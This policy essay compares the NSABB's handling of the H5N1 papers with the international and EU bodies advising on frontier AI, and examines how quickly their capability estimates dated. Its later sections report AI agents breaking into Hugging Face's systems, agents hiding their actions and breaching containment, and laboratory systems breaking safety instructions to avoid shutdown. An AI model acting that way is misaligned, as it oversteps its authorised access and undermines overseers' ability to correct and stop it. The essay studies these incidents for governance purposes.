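In autumn 2011 the US government asked another standing body, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review two unpublished papers on the bird flu virus H5N1. The virus rarely infects people, but it had killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made altered viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for humans.

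The board had to weigh the chance that details of the work might help health officials recognise a dangerous natural strain against the chance that they might help someone make one. In December it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. In a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the members called this unprecedented in the life sciences and compared the situation to Asilomar. The health department agreed and passed on the non-binding advice. The journals held back the papers, and in January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which they later extended to about a year.

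The plan depended on a secure system for giving the missing details to scientists and officials who needed them, but none existed. In February, WHO brought together 22 people, including the researchers. The group concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough across so many countries and legal regimes. It ruled out publishing the papers with details removed and preferred full publication, but only after a review of the safety issues and better public explanation.

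The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It had revised versions of both papers, clarifications from the researchers, unpublished data on the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some further scientific clarification.

The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, that the findings could improve monitoring of the virus, and that withholding them could damage cooperation with affected countries. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper could still be misused soon and that existing monitoring was too weak to benefit much from it. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the votes and both sides' reasons. A minister could see from it exactly what the experts disagreed about, which SAGE's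 minutes rarely showed in 2020.

The US government accepted the advice on 20 April, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

### The complaint about the March meeting

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher on the board who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a leaked letter that NIH officials had chosen an agenda and speakers for the meeting "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He argued that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves and would be affected by the decision. He also called the security briefing useless, though he did not accuse anyone of a sinister motive. These details come from *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) in CIDRAP News, which is published by Osterholm's own research centre.

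NIH denied slanting the agenda. Its associate director for science policy, Amy Patterson, replied that she had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and that Osterholm had neither commented on it nor suggested other experts. She said that the speakers had included people who worked on monitoring the virus, and that Osterholm had presented some of the supposedly missing arguments himself. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) sets out her reply point by point.

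The outcome alone doesn't show that anyone steered the board. WHO's group had reached a similar view a month earlier, and Osterholm himself voted to publish Kawaoka's paper. But NIH had both funded the research and organised the meeting where the board judged whether the results were too dangerous to publish. Conflict-of-interest rules for board members don't cover this. The board could have chosen its own witnesses, or at least asked the dissenting members to name some.

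### US policy since 2012

US policy has since alternated between restricting and allowing risky research. The government began regularly reviewing risky federally funded research in March 2012, paused funding for some flu and coronavirus studies in 2014, and lifted that pause in 2017 under a new review process. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for what it defines as dangerous "gain-of-function" research, broadly work that makes a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible. It replaces a 2024 policy and should take effect in mid-November. The American Society for Microbiology objects that its broad categories would hamper research on outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight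 of foreign collaboration*. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that borderline projects may still get funding after extra review.

### Who could enforce the advice

NIH could enforce the recombinant DNA guidelines because it paid for much of the research. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA. NIH penalised him through his existing grants and made it harder for him to win new ones for three years. Companies that took no federal money could ignore the rules, but some, including Genentech and Eli Lilly, submitted their plans voluntarily.

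The biosecurity board had no comparable power. The authors and journals followed its December advice by choice, and Fouchier's work was also subject to Dutch law. The board saw the papers after NIH had funded the research and the scientists had finished it, so threatening to withhold money was no longer much use. In March, its members wrote that officials should identify such risks early in a project rather than when a paper is ready to publish.

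Neither NIH nor the biosecurity board had a working review procedure at the start. The board still reconsidered its advice in just over three months, because the authors had revised their papers and WHO had called a meeting. Revising the recombinant DNA guidelines took two years from the first draft, but NIH was rewriting rules for a whole field during a political fight, while the board had only two papers to reconsider. The board's quick review was also partly luck, since nothing required anyone to return the papers to it.

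### Whether the first advice was wrong

James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon regretted it and came to think the feared dangers were imaginary. Recombinant DNA research did turn out to carry no unique dangers. Walters replies that nobody could reliably estimate the harm in 1973 or 1975, and that scientists already knew laboratory workers could catch infections from the microbes they studied. He puts the delay to research at two or three years at most. He also believes that the scientists' openness earned public trust, unlike the British government's reassurances about beef. As a former committee member, he has some interest in a favorable verdict, but he is right to judge the advice by what people knew at the time. A modest delay was reasonable when nobody could yet rule out the harm, and the same reasoning justifies other temporary restrictions.

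That defence covers only part of the guidelines. Infection specialists could have told the committee in 1975 that some of the harms it feared were unlikely, so some of the excessive strictness was avoidable. Evidence that did not exist when the committee wrote the rules later showed that the rest was unnecessary.

The biosecurity board also had good reason to reconsider its December advice after it saw the revised papers and new data on the virus. But its plan to share the details privately would not work in time, and the board could have found that out before recommending it, since WHO's group took only two days to do so.

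Withholding the details first was safer, because the journals could publish them later but nobody could have withdrawn them once they were out. NIH, by contrast, could have tightened its containment rules again if a relaxed rule had proved dangerous. The board's second decision therefore needed stronger evidence than NIH's did. Nobody has publicly linked any harm to the two papers since 2012. This is reassuring, but it does not prove the six dissenters wrong, because even a small chance of a pandemic could have justified their votes.

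## The bodies that advise governments on frontier AI

Governments have less control over frontier AI than NIH had over recombinant DNA research, because companies fund most of the work. A government's advisers must either get their evidence from companies or do without it.

Three bodies advise many governments at once. They differ most in what they can find out and in whether anyone has to answer them.

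| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Review the science of general-purpose AI safety | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military | Help enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models |
| Members | A chair, a team of writers and a panel of government nominees | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | 60 experts appointed by the European Commission |
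| What starts its work | A regular cycle of reports | An annual cycle, or the panel's own choice of topic | A request from officials, or members' own initiative |
| Outputs | Reports and shorter updates | Annual reports and thematic briefs | Opinions, recommendations and qualified alerts |
| Access to developers' evidence | No legal power | No legal power | Can ask the Commission to demand documents |
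| Control over publication | The chair is responsible for the text | The panel, without UN approval | The secretariat publishes opinions, except for confidential material |
| How it handles disagreement | The text can note dissent | Broad consensus | Majority vote on alerts |
| Must anyone respond? | No | No | Yes, the AI Office must decide what to do about an alert |

### The International AI Safety Report

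The UK government announced the International AI Safety Report at its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the team that wrote the latest one.

According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the panel of government nominees that advises its chair, Yoshua Bengio, covers 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD. Unlike governments reviewing the IPCC's summaries, the nominees don't approve the text line by line. A government that dislikes a finding can argue against it but can't strike it out. But because governments haven't approved the text, they can ignore it later without contradicting themselves.

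The report's procedures require the writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. If differences remain after an effort to reach consensus, the report can include the dissenting views. SAGE's minutes left such views out in 2020, so these procedures are an improvement, at least as written.

Bengio's team issued two shorter updates to its annual report in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for one publication a year. The UK government alone commissions the report, with no treaty or UN resolution behind it. That let the UK start quickly, but it also means a future British government could end the series by not commissioning another edition.

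### The UN panel and its first thematic brief

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 without consensus, by a vote of 117 to two. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs on 3 March. They first met in person in Madrid in April, according to the panel's home page, and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

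The panel must write an annual report on existing research and present it to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for all countries that has no power to regulate. According to the United Nations, the panel can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year, form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and meets next in New York in May 2027. The panel plans to finish its first comprehensive report (2026) for that year.

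The resolution keeps the panel out of military matters. Governments would probably have been slower to agree to a panel that examined their weapons. But the boundary is hard to draw, because a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can also find flaws in an enemy's software. The EU's AI Act similarly excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

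Between annual reports, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish a thematic brief on any issue it thinks needs one. It published the first on 21 September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio on three conditions that researchers had long warned could lead to a loss of control: an AI system has a misaligned goal (one its developers did not intend), the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said that all three had come together in a real system.

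The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better security would fix the first problem, but it might not stop an agent that understands the safeguards and plans around them.

The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about it as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. That seems the right way to treat weak evidence. However, the press release gives no likelihood or confidence for the more serious concern, so a minister who reads it can't tell whether the panel thinks such behaviour is rare or common in today's agents.

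The panel released its brief about ten weeks after the break-in, which is fast for 40 unpaid people on several continents. It managed this partly by issuing an "advance unedited version" in time for a gathering of world leaders. The label warns readers that the wording may change, so anyone who quotes the brief should note which version they used. The panel had no legal power to question OpenAI and had to rely on what the company and outside investigators were willing to disclose.

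### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, provides for a scientific panel to help the European Commission's AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out how the panel works.

The panel warns the AI Office of systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale harms the most capable models could cause across the EU. It also advises on which models carry such risks and how to test them. National authorities can also ask for its help, but the AI Office decides whether each request is necessary and proportionate.

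The Commission appointed 60 experts in June 2026, the most the regulation allows. At least four-fifths must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and no country in that group may have more than three. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists citizens of every EU country and 13 people from elsewhere, among them two Americans and one Chinese national. Most members work in universities. The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Only Bengio sits on both this panel and the UN's.

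Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. The Commission may dismiss an expert who resigns, loses their independence or breaks confidentiality, which gives members more protection than the US vaccine committee had in 2025. But all 60 terms began together, so if the Commission found the panel awkward, it could replace most of the members in 2028 without dismissing anyone.

No member of the EU panel may work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Unlike the UN panel, it therefore cannot include company scientists, but it has a legal way to obtain the companies' documents.

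The panel has only a narrow route to company documents. For each of the panel's tasks, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. If the rapporteur needs a company's documents, at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, must authorise the request. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the documents from the company. If the Office refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.

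Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read the documents the company sends, and only for a limited time. This protects trade secrets, and a company will probably be more open with three named people than with 60. But if the whole panel later voted on a warning based on those documents, the other 57 members would have to rely on the three readers' account of them.

The panel can also gather evidence publicly. If three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing, and the secretariat must publish the list of participants and the conclusions. The panel can't force a company to reveal anything at a hearing, but a refusal to attend would be visible.

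The AI Office has considerable influence over the panel. It provides the secretariat jointly with the Commission's in-house research service, screens requests for documents and receives the panel's warnings. This arrangement is reasonable when the panel is helping the Office enforce the law, but less so when members want to tell the Office that it has missed something.

### How a qualified alert works

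The panel's most distinctive power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose AI model. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may send one if it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The process has six steps:

1. Members of the panel prepare the alert. They may do this at any time and don't need a request from the AI Office.
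2. The panel votes. At least a simple majority of all members must agree, which means 31 of the 60.
3. The panel sends the alert through a secure online system. It must give a contact at the company, the relevant facts and the reasons for the warning.
4. The AI Office evaluates the alert and decides whether to act within two weeks of receiving it in complete form.
5. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert. If it decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states.
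6. The secretariat, after consulting the panel's chair, appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures.

The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

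This process suits provisional advice because the panel can start it on a suspicion, without proving that a model is dangerous. The AI Office can respond at first by asking the company questions, and little harm is done if the answers are reassuring. A body that could only recommend a recall would have to wait for much stronger evidence.

Other parts of the procedure could discourage members from using it. The Commission pays experts only for tasks the AI Office requests, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are not paid for it. They also have to win 31 votes from people with other jobs. The regulation allows the panel's rules to include a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless someone objects by a deadline. The panel might be able to use one for alerts, depending on how it reads the requirement for a majority decision.

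The two-week deadline is also flexible, because the AI Office can ask for more information at any point before it decides, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel has supplied it. Some flexibility is sensible, since the Office should not rush a decision on a vague alert. But an Office that wanted to avoid a decision could keep asking for more information.

The regulation does not require the AI Office to explain why it closed an alert, although the Office must explain a refusal to request documents. This is odd, since closing an alert is the more serious decision. The public may not learn of the alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests, but the regulation does not specify whether an alert counts as an opinion. There are good reasons to delay publishing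 an alert, since immediate publication could help attackers exploit a weakness or unfairly damage a company that turned out to have done nothing wrong, but they do not justify keeping it secret permanently.

The rules for changing an alert are better because they require the secure system to let the panel correct information in an alert, modify the alert or withdraw it. The panel can therefore fix a wrong figure without appearing to drop the warning, and withdraw a warning that new evidence has made outdated without implying that it was a mistake.

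### The panel's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The panel discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, how well people can monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems.

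After the meeting, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment (the barriers that should have confined it) and whether the EU was affected. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment and model security as a result.

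The question about every instance is probably the most valuable, because journalists and outside researchers can study the incidents that companies have disclosed but can't tell how many others there were. Three breaches in a hundred test runs should lead an adviser to a very different view than three in a million.

On 14 October 2026, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* that the EU was "investigating" the two companies. The Commission refers only to requests for information, which are an early step and don't imply that either company broke the law.

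Euronews also asked whether the AI Act covers models that escape while a developer is testing them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Under a strict reading, the panel could not send an alert about an unreleased model, even one that had already broken into other organisations' computers. The Act's preamble supports the opposite reading, because it says the makers of models with systemic risk should take appropriate measures throughout a model's life. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, the panel's strongest power may not apply to the models that most worry its members.

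The Commission's account of the panel's work up to November mentions no qualified alert. This is not necessarily a failure, because an alert is meant to draw the AI Office's attention to a risk, and the Office already knew about these incidents. Adding questions to the Office's requests was probably also quicker than collecting 31 votes for an alert.

The panel first met in person in Brussels on 23 November. The AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions and asked members to suggest topics for future work. Members also discussed the scope of their first projects, on model evaluation, cyber risk, loss of control, harmful manipulation and related social risks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Five months after its appointment, the panel was still deciding on much of its regular work, although it had already helped with an urgent case.

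Two other EU groups cover overlapping subjects but have different jobs. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which met on 16 November (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*), gives the Commission the views of industry, civil society and academia. A company that objects to a rule can therefore make its case there without a seat on the scientific panel. The European Group on Ethics makes policy recommendations, on request or on its own initiative. In November it issued advice on AI (Ethics Advice Mechanism, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*).

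### Testing bodies and national advisers

A testing body runs experiments on a model and reports the results, which an advisory body weighs against other evidence to give a joint view. If testers find that a model breaks into a simulated company network in three out of ten attempts, advisers still have to judge how closely the simulation resembles a real hospital's network, how many criminals could get hold of the model, and how quickly hospitals could improve their defences.

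Britain started with a taskforce whose main job was to evaluate AI models as a neutral third party, so that companies were not "marking their own homework". When Ian Hogarth, an investor, arrived to lead it in June 2023, the department that housed it employed one frontier AI researcher, who had paused his PhD to take the job. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had more than 50 years' combined experience in frontier AI.

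The taskforce also had an expert advisory board with seven initial members. They included Bengio, the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser. Serving officials could tell the board about threats that no university researcher would hear of, but they could hardly criticise the government in public. Christiano had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team was one of the taskforce's first partners. The department's normal conflict-of-interest rules applied, but in such a small field it would have been difficult to find a qualified adviser without such ties.

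Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the UK taskforce deep access to their models. The UN panel has no such access, but the promises were voluntary and the companies could withdraw them. The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. If an AI incident became a national emergency, COBR could activate SAGE, and the institute's researchers would be obvious people to invite to it.

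The main US body for testing AI models is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the department renamed it and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing models. The centre works with American developers through voluntary agreements. It can also test models that anyone may download, and that autumn it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These evaluations give officials useful evidence, but the centre's staff are government employees, and an evaluation of one company's models is not a consensus statement about the risks of AI.

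Japan, Singapore, Canada and India have set up AI safety institutes as well, and Chinese institutions formed a counterpart in 2025. These bodies may well advise their own governments informally. This differs from a standing panel that publishes a joint view under known rules, because outsiders can't check what an institute told a minister in private or whether its advice later changed.

In the United States, the National Academies advise on AI through full studies and rapid expert consultations. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) lists full studies from 2025 on AI's effects on work and on its benefits and dangers in biology. In 2026 the Academies issued a rapid consultation on what recent advances in AI mean for cybersecurity. They concluded that AI will increase the risks in the near term but could strengthen defences in the long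 run, given investment and coordination.

The Academies have no legal right to a developer's unpublished tests, so a consultation on cybersecurity depends heavily on what companies and testing bodies have released by the time the experts start writing.

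## How quickly advice on AI has gone out of date

Readers can now check the International AI Safety Report's early claims against its later ones. Bengio (2024) called the May 2024 *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* a "snapshot" of research that was "not yet settled science". Its claims about AI's programming and hacking abilities were reasonable when the experts made them but were out of date within two years.

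### Five texts in 21 months

The UK government published the full report in January 2025, but its chapters covered only evidence collected by 5 December 2024. Later that December, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio left the chapters unchanged and added a note explaining that o3 had done much better than earlier models on some of the hardest programming and reasoning tests, including one that he and many other experts had thought out of reach. He cautioned that there was no public information yet on how well o3 did real work.

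Adding a note was a sensible compromise, since rewriting the chapters would have delayed the whole report and other new models would have appeared in the meantime. But the chapters still described the AI of early December, so anyone who quoted one without the note was giving advice that was already out of date when the report was published.

Two updates followed on 15 October and 25 November 2025 (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, October 2025) covered new capabilities and their implications for biological risk, cybersecurity and oversight. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, November 2025) covered safeguards and risk management. In December 2025 a careful reader therefore needed the October update for capabilities, the November update for safeguards, and the January report for everything else.

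The full report of February 2026 brought these subjects together again, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The interim report had sections on copyright, privacy and the environment, but the 2026 report has no chapters on them. The older statements on those subjects were never withdrawn, but they are not being updated in this series.

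Dates on copies can also obscure how old the advice is. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) carries a second date, 1 June 2026, which could make the evidence look six months newer than it is. A research archive posted the interim report in December 2024, seven months after it was published and only weeks before the full report replaced it.

### Three claims since May 2024

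The table starts with the interim report's wording on three subjects. The replacements come from later editions, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the UN panel.

| Subject | Wording in May 2024 | Evidence then | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous task length | AI can "write short computer programs" | Wide agreement among experts about models such as GPT-4 | February 2026: agents reliably complete some half-hour tasks. July 2026: tasks of days or weeks may follow "soon" |
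| Cyber capability | No "substantial evidence" that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | Signs that AI could help with parts of an attack, such as tricking people | December 2025: models complete half of apprentice-level tasks. May 2026: a model completes a simulated attack on a company network |
| Biological misuse | "No strong evidence" that current AI poses this risk | A few limited studies comparing AI with the internet | October 2025: some developers cannot rule out that AI would help novices. July 2026: AI lowers the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood |

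In 2024 the experts gave no figure for how long a task AI could complete alone. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues had a figure of half an hour for programming tasks, based on AI succeeding in about 80 per cent of attempts. That figure was out of date in less than seven weeks. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), published on 20 March by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, implies just over an hour for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

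Later tests suggest that the experts were right about cyber capability in 2024. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models in early 2024 completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level tasks, compared with 50 per cent when the report came out. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still thought that fully automated attacks would be difficult, because AI systems could not carry out long sequences of steps.

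An attack the previous September had already come fairly close to running without people. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to attack 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic said that 80 to 90 per cent of the operations ran without human intervention, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*.

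In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The simulated networks had no defenders and the model started with access to them, so a real attack would be harder. Even so, the claim that AI could not manage long sequences of steps lasted only about three months. An earlier version of the same model had done less well, so even a claim about a named model can go out of date if it doesn't specify the version.

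The biological claim has held up best, partly because it was cautious. In 2024 the experts found no clear evidence that AI made it easier to obtain dangerous pathogens than the internet did, but they warned that future threats were hard to rule out. In 2025 several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These decisions are compatible with the 2024 finding, since developers can lack strong evidence that a model is dangerous and still be unable to rule it out. Part of what changed was how much reassurance developers wanted before releasing a model.

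The evidence also changed. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, stated that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not previously have done. But making a weapon takes much more than succeeding at a laboratory procedure. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI still listed biological misuse among the subjects on which it could not draw confident conclusions.

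The advice on biology in these reports probably changes more slowly because the risk is hard to test. AISI can run a model on a hacking task many times and count the successes. To find out whether AI helps a novice in a laboratory, researchers need novices, a laboratory and a lot of time, and they can't let anyone attempt the dangerous final steps. The uncertainty about biology could therefore last much longer than it did for hacking, whatever the true risk is.

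### AISI's doubling times

AISI measures the length of each of its cyber tasks by the time a human expert needs to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, this was 16 minutes. AISI fits a curve to the results of the best models over time to find how quickly this length doubles.

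As with infections, a doubling time of *d* months means growth of 2^(12/*d*) times in a year.

| AISI's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 16-minute tasks become, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 94 minutes |

Growth from 16 minutes to eight hours would take 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. A hospital replacing its computer systems over three years might have felt safe given the November rate, but would have had reason to hurry given the February one.

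Both figures proved too slow. By May 2026, about eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process. AISI could not tell whether the two models' results were a single jump or the start of a faster trend. Its longest task takes 12 hours, so it could not measure how much longer a task the models could complete. It also had few human timings for the six longest tasks, and some of them may be easier than their estimated lengths suggest.

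A snapshot of something that is growing will be too low by the time people read it, even if it was correct when made. But an estimate of the growth rate should turn out too high about as often as too low, and AISI's was too low twice in a row. Two misses are too few to show a bias, but they are a reason to be suspicious of the next estimate.

Some of the change between November and February may have come from the choice of starting date. The February estimate used only models since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason step by step. AISI's post does not give the period behind the November estimate, and a longer period can produce a slower rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete had doubled every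 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024. Both figures can be right, but without their dates they would look like a sudden acceleration.

Publication also took a while. The government announced the eight-month figure in December 2025. AISI describes the February figure as an internal estimate, which it made public in May. For about three months, a company using the official figure to plan its defences was assuming that AI's hacking ability grew half as fast as AISI thought. AISI may reasonably have wanted to check a surprising result first, but it could have added a line to the December report saying that the figure was under review.

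The wording of the figure varied too. AISI's summary said that "performance in some areas" was doubling every eight months, while the press release referred to the duration of some cyber tasks. The press release was clearer because it specified what was doubling. "Performance" could mean a success rate, and a success rate of 50 per cent can double only once.

### METR's correction

METR measures AI's ability to do software tasks, roughly as AISI does for hacking. Its figures changed in early 2026 for three reasons, one of which was a mistake.

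METR first changed its method. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from January, increased the number of test tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows the old series, labelled 1.0, beside the new one, so readers can see which figures come from which set of tasks. New models also kept doing better, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as already "nearly saturated".

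The mistake was in the statistics. METR assumes that a model's chance *p* of completing a task falls as the task gets longer:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for a task, *h* is the length of task that the model completes in half of attempts, and *β* sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR calls *h* the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). For example, if *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, the model completes tasks of about 1 hour 10 minutes in 80 per cent of attempts. Two correct figures for the same model can therefore differ tenfold, so a minister needs to know which one she has been given.

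METR's calculation also penalised large values of *β*, which made all the curves slightly too flat. The strongest models succeed at most of METR's tasks, so their curves fall to 50 per cent only near the longest tasks, where a flatter curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, the 50 per cent horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, and those of older models changed less.

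This was corrected advice, since the formula had been wrong from the start and no new model or test caused the change. The error had made AI look more capable than it was, so correcting it lowered the estimate, whereas nearly all the other revisions raised estimates. If task lengths double every 4.2 months, as AISI calculated from METR's results, a 20 per cent reduction equals about six weeks of progress.

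METR published its explanation of the mistake with an account of other possible errors, most of which matter more. Its horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, mainly because they depend on which tasks are in the set. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from about 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can change the result. METR had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Errors in those estimates may have inflated the best models' horizons by a further large but very uncertain amount.

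A METR researcher had already warned in a January note (METR, 2026) that people overstate the precision of the figures. He added that a time horizon describes how much human work a task would take, not how long an AI can work independently. The AI may finish that task much faster or fail at another that people find easy.

### The UN panel's report and the July incidents

The UN panel used the same line of research in its preliminary report of 1 July 2026. It concluded that, if task lengths kept doubling every four to seven months, AI agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The panel did not define "soon". Going from 12 hours to a 40-hour working week takes 1.7 doublings, or seven months at the faster rate and a year at the slower one. But METR had no task longer than 30 hours, so its tests could not have confirmed the prediction. The 12-hour figure also describes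 tasks that agents fail half the time.

Some of the report's evidence was already old when the report appeared. The panel wrote that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. METR had reported in March that Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86 per cent of attempts on four RE-Bench tasks, up from at most 50 per cent for the previous model. The panel did warn that the published results were "a floor, not a ceiling", which kept the passage from being misleading, but a newer result would have been more useful.

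The panel was more up to date on hacking. It reported that recent models had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla had fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Defenders were using these abilities, but attackers could use them too.

The panel also warned that nobody could guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions, and that there was growing evidence that they sometimes had not. Its main example was of AI systems in laboratories that had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Later in July, the public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face. The general warning still held, but the evidence behind it was out of date because the clearest cases no longer came from experiments.

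The break-in happened after publication, so this was not an error by the panel. The panel replaced this part of its advice in its brief of 21 September, less than 12 weeks after the report. An official who relied on the July text in August would have had the right conclusion but weaker grounds for it.

The incidents' effect on an older claim is harder to judge. In May 2024 the experts reported a "broad consensus" that AI lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. They defined loss of control as society being unable to constrain AI even when it was clearly doing harm. Under that definition the claim was still true after the break-in, because people could still stop the agents. But a reader who had taken it to mean that AI systems would stay where developers put them would have been wrong by July 2026. The definition was in the same paragraph as the claim, but people who quote a claim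 often omit its definition.

### Confidence and reasons to revise

The interim report described agreement and evidence with phrases such as "most experts agree" and "no strong evidence", but it had no common scale for them like the IPCC's. It gave no probability for a large cyber attack or an attack with a biological weapon, and noted that researchers debated how likely such events were.

It was more precise about computing power. It predicted that, if recent trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times as much computing power as the largest models published in 2023. Anyone can check this prediction because it gives an amount, a date and a condition. The experts could hardly have been as exact about biological weapons, but they could have said how strong a study would need to be to change their minds.

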